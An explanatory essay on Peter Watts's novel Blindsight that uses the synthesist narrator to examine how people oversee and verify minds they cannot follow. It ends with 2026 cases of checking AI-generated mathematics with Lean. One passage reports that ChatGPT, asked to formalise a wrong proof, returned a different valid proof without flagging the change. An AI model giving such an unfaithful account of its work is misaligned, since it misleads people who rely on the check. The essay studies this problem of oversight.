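# The Synthesist and the Ship's AI in Peter Watts's Blindsight: Human Oversight of Minds Nobody Understands

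## The novel, its crew and its official chain of command

*Blindsight*, by Peter Watts, is a science fiction novel about humanity's first contact with an alien intelligence. Its narrator, Siri Keeton, is a synthesist aboard the spaceship Theseus. He turns the findings of experts whom ordinary people can no longer follow into something those people can use, though he doesn't understand the experts himself. The people who sent the ship learn what its experts are doing through him. The ship runs under an artificial intelligence that the crew call the Captain. It talks only to the mission commander, so the experts learn what it thinks from a commander they cannot second-guess. Both arrangements raise the question of how much a person can usefully oversee without understanding it.

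Peter Watts is a Canadian marine biologist, born in Calgary in 1958, who published his first story in 1990. Before *Blindsight* he wrote the Rifters novels (1999–2005), in which employers rebuild workers' bodies and deliberately damage their minds so that they can run power stations on the floor of the Pacific. The main characters of *Blindsight* are also people altered to suit a job. Tor Books published the novel on 3 October 2006. It was shortlisted for the Hugo Award, and its Japanese translation later won the Seiun Award. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Watts, Peter* calls it perhaps his most impressive single work. The full text is free on his website under a Creative Commons licence. A sequel, *Echopraxia*, followed in 2014.

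### The plot

On 13 February 2082, 65,536 objects burn up over the Earth at the same moment, in an even grid that covers almost every square metre of the planet. The press names them Fireflies. Most people conclude that somebody has taken humanity's picture. A space probe then picks up a radio signal from a comet beyond Neptune, aimed somewhere other than Earth. The authorities send two waves of robot probes to the comet, followed by the ship Theseus, with five crew in hibernation. The comet blows up when the second wave scans it with radar, and it appears to have been a decoy. Theseus changes course while the crew sleep. They wake almost five years late, over half a light year from home, approaching a dark body ten times as massive as Jupiter.

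A black, thorny structure almost thirty kilometres across orbits it and is still growing. It hails the ship in good English, gives its name as Rorschach and advises the visitors to leave. After hours of conversation, the ship's linguist decides that Rorschach doesn't understand the words it uses. The commander orders the crew inside. An hour there delivers a fatal dose of radiation even through shielding, so the ship's medical pods repair the damage after each visit. On the sixth orbit a membrane snaps shut across a tunnel, the crew's robots fire lasers at it, and a reflected beam kills the biologist.

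His replacement comes out of hibernation the same day. The crew find Rorschach's inhabitants, many-armed animals they call scramblers, and they kill one and capture two. The scramblers prove far more intelligent than people but have no consciousness, which leads the crew to suspect that self-awareness is a wasteful accident that intelligence doesn't need. Open fighting follows, and Theseus finally uses its antimatter to destroy Rorschach, along with itself and everyone aboard.

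Only Siri gets away. The ship launches him towards Earth in an escape pod with what the mission has learned, and the journey will take decades. A message from his father makes him suspect that someone else has since taken control of Earth, and that the people he was supposed to report to may no longer be able to listen.

### The crew and what was done to them

Three of the characters' own terms matter throughout this report. A *baseline* is a person without major augmentation. People use the word loosely, and an old friend calls Siri a baseline even though he has a good deal of hardware in his skull. *Inlays* are implants that feed information straight into the brain. *ConSensus* is the ship's shared data system, which the crew reach through their inlays. It holds telemetry, medical files and the crew's working displays, and they can use it to look up an unfamiliar term in the middle of a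 conversation, which Siri calls pulling up a subtitle. Access is wide but limited. On waking, Siri can retrace the ship's course, but someone has locked the communications logs, and he cannot tell whether it was Mission Control, the commander or the ship.

Everyone aboard carries a few spliced genes that let them survive years of hibernation. Beyond that, their alterations differ with their work.

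Isaac Szpindel, the biologist and ship's doctor, has given up much of his ordinary sense of his own body so that he can perceive directly through the medical laboratory's instruments. He hears X-rays, sees in ultrasound and can taste the results of a blood test. He also twitches constantly and cannot feel his own fingertips without feedback gloves.

Robert Cunningham is Isaac Szpindel's backup and spends the first part of the story frozen. He has similar extra senses but different side effects. The nerve tissue that would normally move his face has been put to other uses, so his face is expressionless, and an accident during surgery on his temporal lobe left him without most gendered pronouns.

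Susan James, the linguist, chose to have surgeons partition her brain. It houses four conscious personalities, whom the crew call the Gang of Four, and a few dozen unconscious modules for processing language, all working in parallel. Susan is the original, and the others call her Mom. Michelle is shy and has synaesthesia, so starlight feels to her like fine needles rolling across the skin. Sascha is blunt and quick to take offence. Cruncher, the only male, does heavy pattern analysis and rarely speaks in company. They take turns running the body. The point of the surgery is speed. When Rorschach first hails the ship, the Gang decode the signal and start answering in under three minutes.

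Major Amanda Bates, the crew's soldier, has a reinforced body and an interface to a troop of armed robots, called grunts, which the ship's factory builds for her. When she was a lieutenant, four men from her own side tortured and killed the comrades of a captured saboteur, and Bates let the prisoner take revenge on them. Her decision led to a ceasefire and very nearly to her execution. Some people wondered whether her superiors put her on Theseus for her talents or to get an embarrassing hero off the planet.

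Jukka Sarasti, the commander, is a vampire. Vampires in this novel are an extinct offshoot of humanity that preyed on people in the Pleistocene. Geneticists have brought them back because they can see patterns and hold rival views of a thing in mind at once in ways no human can. The sight of right angles gives them seizures, so they died out when people began to build. They now depend on a drug to live among buildings, which gives humans a way to control them. Sarasti usually wears a dark visor to avoid alarming the others. He avoids the past tense, says little, and tends to announce conclusions without explaining how he reached them.

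Surgeons removed half of Siri's brain in early childhood to stop his epilepsy, and he now has prosthetics alongside the remaining half. He says he lost his empathy in the operation. When he was eight, his only friend told him that the real Siri had died and some other child had grown back in his place. He learned to get along with people by watching them, working out the rules of their behaviour and copying it. He now does this kind of observation professionally. He can read a crewmate's mood, and often what seems to be a whole train of thought, from posture and facial movements, and he applies the same skill to technical work he cannot understand.

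Except for Bates, whose losses are less obvious, each human crew member has gained an ability and lost something ordinary: touch, facial expression, a single self or empathy. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggests that these deficiencies are what equip the crew to understand what they meet. The same deficiencies make the specialists hard for anyone at home to understand, which is the official reason for sending a synthesist.

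### Who answers to whom, officially

Mission Control, the authorities on Earth who sent the ship, is at the top of the chain of command. It can set the purpose of the voyage, but by the time the crew wake, the ship is too far away for it to rule on events there in time to matter. Bates estimates that feedback from home would take fourteen months, or about seven months for a signal each way. During the first visits to Rorschach, local interference also keeps Siri's reports from going out.

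Sarasti commands the mission on site. Bates is the only officer among the humans, but the mission is not under military jurisdiction, and she describes herself as a consultant if things go well and a bodyguard if they do not. The specialists can advise, argue and object, but none of them has a veto. When Szpindel and James argue over whether each of her personalities should get a vote, Sarasti ends the argument by saying, "We don't vote here." The humans mostly accept this. Szpindel thinks they would not need vampires if they were able to second-guess them.

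Officially, the Captain is the AI that runs the ship, Theseus. It steers, builds probes, assembles images from scattered sensor readings and operates the pods that put the crew to sleep and heal them. Theseus carries no pilots or engineers because machinery does their work better. Siri says people are aboard only because nobody has yet perfected software for first contact. If the ship cannot fly itself, the crew can fly it through their inlays. If that also fails, they can use a cramped two-seat cockpit, though nobody expects to need it.

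All this makes the Captain sound like equipment, but on any other ship its title would belong to the person in charge. Sarasti calls it Captain, so the others do too. He is its official intermediary, the one it speaks to, and he spends long stretches alone in his tent with a direct line to it. The Encyclopedia's entry states outright that an AI commands the ship, but the crew aren't certain, and it stays unclear who is really giving the orders until late in the book.

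The planners put four spare crew members in hibernation, one for each of the humans, including Siri. Whatever their reasons, Sarasti, the commander, is the only one in the official chain of command for whom they sent no replacement.

Siri watches the specialists, asks questions and writes summaries for Mission Control. He tells Bates that he takes no part in decisions or research and doesn't interfere with anything he has come to study. Szpindel calls him "commissar", after the political officers whom the Soviet state attached to army units to watch the commanders. Szpindel means it as a friendly joke, but Siri hears more in it. Siri did not exactly volunteer for the mission. His father, Jim Moore, a colonel in planetary defence, warned him that the call was coming, and during the conversation Siri worked out that the authorities had cancelled his previous contract to free him for this one.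 He also understood that they had ways of making him willing if he refused.

### The man telling the story

Siri narrates the whole novel, and he is unreliable. He tells the story after it is over, alone in the pod and talking to himself. He used to believe that his childhood surgery made him objective, but he is much less sure when he looks back.

Nearly halfway through the novel, Siri admits that his crewmates never talked the way he has been quoting them. They mixed half a dozen languages with gestures and private idioms, and a faithful transcript would read as gibberish. He has instead been conveying what they meant, at a level he thinks his audience can handle. He makes an exception for Susan James, who fitted her words to her listeners and whom he trusts to speak for herself. Most of the dialogue in *Blindsight* is therefore Siri's work as a synthesist. That includes the wording of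 Bates's and Szpindel's remarks about machines and command, though the opinions may well be their own.

Siri takes even more liberty with other people's thoughts. When Bates tells him that one of James's arguments makes sense, he immediately tells the reader that she doesn't believe it. He may be right, but the reader has only his word for it, and he concedes elsewhere that he never knows how he arrives at such readings. He also narrates scenes at which he was not present, including one from the point of view of a space probe and another from that of Bates's prisoner. Rorschach's magnetic fields make everyone who enters it hallucinate. The hallucinations continue after the crew return to the ship, where Siri keeps glimpsing many-jointed shapes and cannot always tell whether he has seen an intruder or is hallucinating.

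Siri's testimony about events such as Szpindel's death, the ship's change of course and the order to enter Rorschach is more reliable than his testimony about motives, because several people witnessed these events or instruments recorded them. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that the sequel, *Echopraxia*, suggests Siri's whole transmission may be an alien forgery made to manipulate the people who receive it. This is only a hint in a later book, however, and a reader who fully accepted it could not treat any event in the transmission as established.

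## How a synthesist translates what he does not understand

Siri gives his fullest account of his job early in the novel, just after a call in which his father warns him about the mission and says he would undo whatever made Siri what he is, if he could. Siri then calls himself "the bridge between the bleeding edge and the dead center." The bleeding edge is the augmented specialists and machines whose research ordinary people can't follow, and the dead center is everybody else. He adds that he stands between the Wizard of Oz and the man behind the curtain, then corrects himself: "I am the curtain." Siri never settles whether he is more like a bridge, which gets people across, or the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz*, which hides an ordinary man working the machinery of a fake wizard.

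### Why the job exists

Siri admits that his trade has disreputable predecessors. Rulers have always employed people to sweeten bad news or exaggerate an enemy, because even a police state can't use force on all of its citizens all of the time. These people seldom tried to make anything clearer. In Siri's account, the demand for clarity came when research outgrew the human brain. Some subjects now have too many parts to keep track of, and others have dimensions nobody can picture. People therefore built or altered minds that could cope, but these minds were bad at explaining themselves. Computers design their own successors, whose messages sound to their recipients like the ramblings of dementia.

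Whoever asked the question now has an answer but can't follow the analysis behind it. Siri says they can't verify the answer either, but people can sometimes verify an answer without following the analysis. Whoever asked can take the answer on faith or hire a synthesist.

Siri's last job before the mission was for a divided team at the Kurzweil Institute who were sure they were about to solve the "quantum-glial paradox", a fictional problem that had held up AI research for decades. They promised that once they solved it, the first upload of a human personality would be eighteen months away and reliable emulation of human consciousness two years away. Anyone deciding whether to keep funding the work would presumably have relied on Siri's account of it, but Siri could not have told them whether the paradox was close to a solution.

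### What flattening does

Siri calls his work flattening, a word he borrows from geometry. A synthesist squashes a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, into two dimensions, and a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no separate inside and outside, into three. Siri hopes that his "honorable twisting of the truth" hasn't broken any of its load-bearing pylons. A flattened finding can leave out a great deal as long as it keeps whatever the conclusion depends on.

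These comparisons are more damaging than Siri seems to notice. A Klein bottle needs four dimensions to exist without passing through itself, so flattening one into a three-dimensional model adds an intersection, where the neck goes through the side, that the real surface doesn't have.

Translation can also remove something without leaving a visible gap. Robert Paglino, the childhood friend who told Siri that the real Siri had died, later brings up the Necker cube, a wireframe drawing of a box. One panel seems to be at the front, then at the back. The drawing fits two different boxes because the artist has left out the depth that would tell them apart. A human viewer sees one complete box at a time and has no sense that anything is missing. (Vampires see both at once, which Paglino considers an enormous advantage.) Someone who reads a flattened report has no sense of what is missing either,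 and the report doesn't flip, as the drawing eventually does, to reveal that there is another way to see it.

Siri also likes to describe his work as rotating the shape of information, but flattening can't be reversed the way a rotation can. Many solids cast the same shadow, so nobody can recover a solid from its shadow alone. When he defends flattening by citing what he calls the "rotational topology of information", he wrongly implies that it is as safe as a process that can be undone.

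### What people call him, and what he suspects

Siri is formally called a synthesist, and on the street a jargonaut or a poppy. Specialists may call him a mole or a chaperone if they think he is mangling their hard-won results for powerful people interested only in market share. Szpindel's "commissar" is a similar name. A mole passes on secrets and a chaperone keeps watch, so the specialists seem to object to being watched at least as much as to having their work simplified.

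Chelsea, his future girlfriend, used to rewire people's brains to adjust their tastes. When they meet, she gives a kinder description of his profession: "Explaining the Incomprehensible to the Indifferent." He says he prefers to think of it as linking the people who make breakthroughs with the people who take the credit. Both are joking, but neither describes an audience that is trying very hard to understand.

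Siri himself suspects something worse, that the whole arrangement is "some grand consensual con" in which the swindlers and their victims cooperate. He knows the justifications for his job by heart but has never convinced himself of them. As he sees it, people don't want to admit that their creations have surpassed them, so they appoint a priest to interpret the gods, and he suits the part because he threatens nobody. Perhaps, he says, the Singularity (the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence) happened years ago and everyone is too embarrassed to mention it.

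Aboard Theseus, Bates inspects newly built combat robots by eye, although Siri notes that the most basic diagnostic would catch anything she could see. When she asks him whether software could do his job without him, he answers that software can do a lot of things and that people have chosen to do some of them themselves. He gives her inspections as an example, and she concedes the point. The comparison is odd, because by his own account her inspections do nothing for the robots. If it holds, a human writes the synthesist's reports because people prefer that a human write them.

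None of this proves he is a fraud. People might want a human in the job for sentimental reasons and still get accurate reports from him, if his method can work.

### The Chinese Room

Chelsea twice asks Siri Keeton how he does his work. When they first meet, she wants to know how he comprehends people who are supposed to be incomprehensible. He says it helps to find everybody else incomprehensible too, and she takes this for a joke. Later, she asks how he can translate something he doesn't understand. He tells her that he is a conduit, that understanding isn't his job, and that if he could understand the specialists, they wouldn't be very far ahead of him. He thinks outsiders can't accept that a pattern carries its own intelligence apart from its meaning. If he handles the pattern correctly, the content "comes along for the ride." He explains this with a thought experiment that is about a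 century old by his time.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, but he has batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside send in more symbols, and he follows the rules to send other symbols back. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are questions about a story and his replies are the answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. Searle was arguing against the claim that a computer program literally understands stories if it can answer questions about them, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. Since he could carry out such a program himself and understand nothing, he concluded that running a program is never enough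 for understanding.

Other people had already imagined workers who perform a skilled task without knowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Alan Turing wrote in 1948 about a chess program on paper that a person could run without knowing chess or even knowing that he was playing it. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours passing binary numbers to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The students are closer to Siri than the man in the room is, because they translate rather than converse. Siri draws the same distinction when he tells Chelsea that the room covers only part of his job, and only in principle, and that he is really taking in Cantonese and replying in German.

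His argument, laid out in steps, is roughly this:

1. A specialist's finding has a form, meaning the way its parts relate to one another. Someone can make out that form without knowing what the parts mean.
2. Whatever the reader needs from the finding depends on its form.
3. There are rules for turning the form into a simpler one that keeps what the reader needs.
4. Siri has learned these rules and applies them correctly.
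5. So Siri's report gives the reader what the reader needs, even though Siri doesn't understand the finding.

If the first four statements are true, so is the last. But the Chinese Room can't help Siri show that they are true. Siri needs a reason to believe that his own rules are good, whereas Searle assumes that the programmers have written rules good enough to produce perfect answers, because he wants to know whether understanding follows.

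It also matters where the rules came from. A programmer writing rules for the room could test them on people who speak Chinese. Nobody can check Siri's translations that way, since a reader who could follow the specialists wouldn't need him. When Chelsea asks how he keeps millions of rules straight, he says that he does it unconsciously, like riding a bike, by imagining how his "targets" behave. He is predicting people, which matching squiggles in the room doesn't require. So he does understand how people act, and he is betting that this can substitute for understanding their subject.

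### Where form is enough and where it isn't

Sometimes a person can check an argument by its form alone, without understanding its content. Siri describes his profession as a cross between profilers, information theorists and proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs line by line. One rule of proof allows the line "B" after the lines "if A, then B" and "A". A clerk can check that a line obeys this rule, whatever A and B are about. If the opening lines are true and every later line obeys a rule like this one, the conclusion is true. The clerk doesn't need to understand the proof because logicians, who knew what "if" means, have already shown that the rule never leads from true statements to a false one.

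Engineers do something similar with error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats every binary digit three times, so that 101 becomes 111 000 111, and interference flips one digit, so that 110 000 111 arrives. A machine can recover 101 by taking the majority in each group of three, whatever the message means. If interference flips two digits in the same group, the machine restores the wrong digit without any sign of trouble. Siri has a rough equivalent of the extra digits, since he takes in a specialist's posture and hesitations along with the words, and a mismatch can alert him that something is wrong. But nobody designed these cues as a code or has worked out how much error they can handle.

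The novel also has cases where form isn't enough, and in one of them Siri relies on the understanding he tells Chelsea he doesn't need. As Theseus closes in on Rorschach, it keeps lurching to avoid rocks, and Bates wonders aloud whether Rorschach is steering them. Sarasti replies that the corrections are normally distributed and insignificant. Siri comments that Sarasti must have meant this statistically, because the lurching feels significant enough to everyone else. To a statistician, "insignificant" means that the pattern is no different from chance, but an official at Mission Control would probably take it to mean that there is nothing to worry about. The word looks the same in both senses, and Siri picks the right one because he knows what it means.

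Siri could reply that context is part of form. Sarasti had just mentioned a normal distribution, and a large enough rulebook could treat that phrase as a cue for the statistical sense. This is a fair answer for a word that has caused trouble before, but it doesn't help with new ambiguities, and Siri is on Theseus because the crew expect to meet things that nobody has met yet.

A synthesist can pass on a false premise even more easily. In 2076 a sky survey picked up a burst of X-rays from an apparently empty patch of sky. Astronomers assumed that anything big enough to produce the burst would be visible, saw nothing there and put it down to a statistical artefact. Their reasoning was valid, but the assumption was wrong. The likely source was the dark body that Theseus eventually reaches, which could have produced the burst if its magnetic field was twisted enough. Even the most careful summary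 of the astronomers' argument would have repeated their mistake, because catching it required knowledge of magnetic fields.

Siri has a different problem when a concept is new. When Michelle asks Szpindel whether Rorschach is hostile, he says that people learned such words for life on Earth and that the words may not apply here. He settles for "something like hostile". In a report for ordinary readers, Siri can write "hostile", which drops Szpindel's warning, or coin a term they won't understand. If he relies on rules distilled from earlier translations, he can only choose words that somebody has already used.

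Watts gives another reason for doubt in his notes to the novel. He based the crew's mixture of languages on the linguist David Graddol's suggestion that science should keep several grammars in use, because language leads thought and a single universal language would limit what scientists can see. If that is right, Siri can't restate a finding in a plainer form without changing its content.

In his most impressive reading of the crew, Siri recognised an idea he understood. He says he could tell that the ship's linguist was about to diagnose Rorschach as a Chinese Room before she reached that conclusion herself. But he already knew all about Chinese Rooms and thought he was one, so the episode doesn't prove that he can translate without understanding.

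### The limit on any report

A synthesist with perfect rules would still face a limit, which information theorists call the data-processing inequality. It applies to a chain with three links:

truth → finding → report

The specialist investigates the truth and arrives at a finding. Siri works from the finding and has no other access to the truth. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, and someone choosing among *n* equally likely possibilities has log₂ *n* bits of it. The information that a finding carries about the truth, written I(truth; finding), is the amount by which learning the finding reduces a person's uncertainty about the truth. The inequality is then

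I(truth; report) ≤ I(truth; finding).

Siri's report can't carry more information about the truth than the finding did, however clever he is. It carries as much only if he keeps everything in the finding that bears on the truth. A reversible change, such as a rotation, keeps everything, but flattening usually loses something.

Suppose there are eight equally likely hypotheses about Rorschach, and Szpindel establishes which one is correct. His finding carries log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of information. Siri reports only "hostile" or "not hostile", and four of the hypotheses fall under each heading. A reader told "hostile" still has four possibilities left, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so the report has delivered 1 bit and lost 2.

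Now suppose two of the hostile hypotheses call for running away and two call for attacking at once. The reader has no reason to prefer either response and will choose correctly half the time. Szpindel's finding would have settled the question. The reader also can't tell that anything is missing, because Siri writes the same word in all four cases. Asking him what he meant and hearing back would take more than a year, because the ship is over half a light year from home.

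The number of bits is not the whole story, however. Suppose that the four harmless hypotheses all call for staying to talk. Siri could then flatten the same finding in several ways:

| What the reader receives | Information about the truth | How often the reader's best choice is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 50% |
| Whether the correct hypothesis has an odd or even number, with each action split evenly between odd and even | 1 bit | 50% |
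| "Hostile" or "not hostile" | 1 bit | 75% |
| "Run", "attack" or "talk" | 1.5 bits | 100% |
| Szpindel's full finding | 3 bits | 100% |

The odd-or-even report is worthless, although it carries exactly as much information as the report on hostility. Half a bit more than the report on hostility, used for the right distinction, gives the reader everything needed to act. Siri can therefore discard half of Szpindel's finding without doing any harm, provided he discards the correct half. The distinctions he must keep are the load-bearing pylons he worries about. He can't find them by looking at the shape of Szpindel's reasoning, because whether a difference between two hypotheses matters depends on what they mean and on what the reader is deciding. Szpindel could tell him which differences matter, or Mission Control could send a list of the decisions it expects to make. Either would improve his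 reports, but he would be relying on someone else's understanding.

The inequality applies whether or not the person reporting a finding understands it. A first-rate biologist who cut the finding down to "hostile" would lose the same 2 bits. But a biologist might also know something about the truth from another source, which is how a colleague can catch a false premise. The chain then no longer describes the situation, because information is reaching the report by a second route.

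Siri can also draw on how people behave. If Szpindel writes "not hostile" while his posture shows that he doubts it, and Siri reads the posture correctly, Siri's report can contain more information than Szpindel's written finding, though no more than Szpindel's words and behaviour together. This seems a better argument for employing a synthesist than anything Siri says to Chelsea, and it doesn't depend on the Chinese Room.

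The inequality also leaves out how easy a message is to use. A finding is useless to Mission Control if nobody there can read it. Near the end of the novel, Sarasti displays data as a set of screaming faces, and Watts explains in his notes that this is a real statistical technique called Chernoff faces. Each variable controls one feature of a drawn face, such as the width of the mouth, so that people can use their talent for reading faces to interpret numbers. He cites research that found the faces conveyed the essentials of a data set better than ordinary graphs and tables. The faces contain no more information than the table behind them, but a person can get more out of them. This is the case for flattening, although someone still has to decide which variable controls which feature.

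### "The system understands"

Siri tells Chelsea that the Chinese Room argument is a fallacy. She replies that it sounds spot-on to her, since he doesn't understand Cantonese or German. "The system understands," he says, meaning the whole room, of which the man inside is only one part. He adds that nobody expects a single neuron to understand English. Chelsea says that a single neuron is sometimes all she can spare. She has more, increasingly personal questions coming, and he heads them off by flirting.

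Philosophers call Siri's answer the systems reply, and Searle responded to it in 1980. He imagined the man memorising the rules and symbols and doing all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside the man, but he still has no idea which symbol means hamburger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several attempts to rescue the reply. David Cole and Ned Block suggest that the man's head would then hold two persons, only one of whom speaks Chinese, which seems less outlandish in a novel where Susan James's head holds four. Jack Copeland objects that nobody can infer what a whole lacks from what one of its parts lacks. He seems right that the man's ignorance doesn't show that the system is ignorant, but this leaves open whether the system understands anything.

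Siri could give up this debate without losing much. The system he belongs to includes Szpindel, Bates and Susan James, who understand their own work. The system therefore contains plenty of understanding, but only the specialists have it.

In the Chinese Room thought experiment, the people outside the room can read Chinese and would notice if the answers turned into nonsense. Siri compares his work to translating Cantonese into German, and his readers know only German. They can tell whether the German is fluent but not whether it matches the Cantonese, and Siri can't tell them.

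He might widen the system to include Mission Control. Then he could say that the system understood Rorschach even if an official read the word "hostile" and ordered a retreat when Szpindel's finding called for an attack. But calling the official part of a system that understands, as a neuron is part of a brain, would not improve the official's even chance of being right.

Siri's readers would benefit from evidence that his reports tend to be right. People rely on a thermometer, which understands nothing, because somebody has compared it with other thermometers. Siri may well have earned his reputation on Earth in much the same way, since his father calls him the most qualified person for the mission. But he earned it with human specialists working on human problems. His reports on aliens can't be checked this way because nobody has written one before.

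## Checking an answer one cannot follow

Siri defends his profession with a complaint about the superior minds people have built: "you can't understand their analysis and you can't verify their answers."

He puts the two failures side by side, as though anyone who suffers from the first must suffer from the second. Spelled out, the argument would be:

1. People can't follow how a superior mind reached its answer.
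2. So they can't verify the answer.
3. So they have to take it on faith.

Both steps can fail. People can often check that an answer is right without knowing how it was reached. When they can't, they may still know how often the same source has been right before. That record is weaker evidence than verification, but much better than taking the answer on faith.

Hiring Siri doesn't help much even if he meant only the hard cases, where no check is possible and no record exists. A perfect report from him would only state the unverified answer clearly, and its reader would have to trust Siri as well as the machine.

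### Understanding, verification and trust

Someone who understands an analysis can see how its steps lead to the conclusion, and could say what would change if a step were different. Verifying an answer means establishing, by any method, that it is right. Trusting a track record means expecting the next answer to be right because the earlier ones were.

The crew's first briefing has an example of verification without understanding. Astronomers on Earth stacked a thousand telescope images and ran the result through a dozen filters to find the dark body that Theseus is approaching. For a long time they had only statistical evidence of it. Szpindel can know they were right without following the filtering, because the ship has flown there and the body is in front of him.

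In the same briefing, the crew rely on a theory that is easy to follow but that they haven't verified, which is that the comet was a decoy. Sascha objects that people who want to stay hidden don't light up the sky with fireworks. Sarasti, the commander, briefly shows his teeth, and she goes quiet. He explains that the aliens gave up stealth for speed. Susan James, taking over the body from Sascha, admits that she has no better theory. Nobody at the table has a record of being right about aliens, so this is about as close as the novel gets to taking someone's word on faith. The crew carry on with the theory because nobody can think of another and Sarasti has frightened the person who objected.

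### When checking is easier than finding

Suppose someone wants to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,633. Trying the primes in order takes 24 divisions before one works. But if a stranger says the answer is 89 and 97, a single multiplication confirms it, regardless of who the stranger is or how they got the answer. For larger numbers, the gap between the work of finding the primes and the work of checking them grows enormously.

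Mathematical proofs can have the same feature if the author writes out every line strictly enough for a clerk to check. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer do the checking. The author states the theorem and supplies the steps in Lean, and the program checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. A finished Lean proof has none of the gaps that an author can otherwise leave for expert readers to fill.

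In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used this method on a large scale. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts covered 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields, and came from a model that the public can't use. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, as OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains.

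Even specialists can't follow the machine's analysis in some of these manuscripts, which is the first half of Siri's complaint. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague said "it would have gone straight into the bin" if it had reached him as a journal editor.

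People can sometimes check an answer they cannot follow. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. A computer can check every step of those proofs, even for a mathematician who can't get through the first page.

According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain problems. Errors turned up within a day. On 7 October the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics. Andrew Sutherland, a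 mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he worries about the proofs that no computer has checked, which are the majority.

People who rely on Lean are still trusting a machine, as someone on Siri's side could object, but they have good reasons to trust it that they don't have for a mind far beyond their own. Lean isn't smarter than they are. People wrote it, other people can read how it works, and it checks every proof in the same way, so whatever confidence they build up in it carries over to the next proof.

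### What a computer-checked proof leaves open

Lean confirms that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement matches what the person asking meant.

Suppose, for example, that a mathematician asks whether the cubes of two whole numbers greater than zero can add up to the cube of another. Mathematicians have known for centuries that they can't. But if whoever writes the question in Lean forgets the words "greater than zero", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and the computer will correctly certify that a cube can be the sum of two cubes. The mathematician then gets the wrong answer even though every step of the proof is valid.

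Anyone can spot the slip in this example, but a research problem may rest on pages of definitions, all of which must be right. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems. Still, reading a statement is usually much less work than reading a proof, and people can keep this part of the job for themselves as long as they understand the question, even if they never understand the answer.

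A formal proof can also differ from the written one, as it did for OpenAI's most famous result. In September 2026 the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down when the fluid starts out moving smoothly. OpenAI concluded that they can. According to Mint, its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. OpenAI published a written paper and a Lean proof, which it described as a formalisation of the paper's results.

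Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean proof and found that they don't match. One bound in the written proof requires four extra derivatives of a function (roughly, four extra degrees of smoothness). The corresponding Lean theorem requires five, so it proves something weaker. The Lean proof also uses a different method to reach a different bound on a pressure term, and the two bounds are hard to compare. The final theorem may be correct, but the computer hasn't checked the written argument for it.

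They also show how such a mismatch can arise, using a problem simple enough to do by hand. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0, the wrong factorisation gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. Asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT produced a correct proof with the correct factors. Anyone who took the Lean proof as evidence for the written one would have accepted a wrong argument.

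The reason is that an AI system translating a proof into Lean typically keeps revising its attempt until Lean accepts it. Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem, whether or not it is the one the system was supposed to translate. If the original proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by replacing it with a different one. Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't help, because someone would then have to check that translation too.

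They go further and argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which is predicting whether any given program will eventually stop. No computer can do that in every case. But their claim is about all possible texts. People can still translate a particular paper faithfully, and others can still discover that a translation is unfaithful, as they did.

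The arrangement closely resembles the one aboard Theseus. The Lean proof corresponds to the specialist's finding, and the paper corresponds to the synthesist's report. A computer has checked the proof, but everybody reads the paper, which could misstate it. Siri's flattening has the same weakness, since he could misstate a correct finding. The mathematicians are better off than Mission Control, though, because a few people can read both the proof and the paper and compare them.

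The mismatch matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down, because they need just the Lean proof and a correct statement of the problem. Bastounis and colleagues don't say the written proof is wrong, and Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician who wants to use a step from the paper in another problem is in a worse position, because a computer may not have checked that step.

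People may also be unable to check an answer because they haven't been allowed to see it, however intelligent they are. In late October OpenAI announced that its model had settled part of another famous problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, exists as a mathematical object. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof until a committee of five physicists is convinced. Other mathematicians can take the announcement on faith or wait, and they would be in the same position if the proof were easy.

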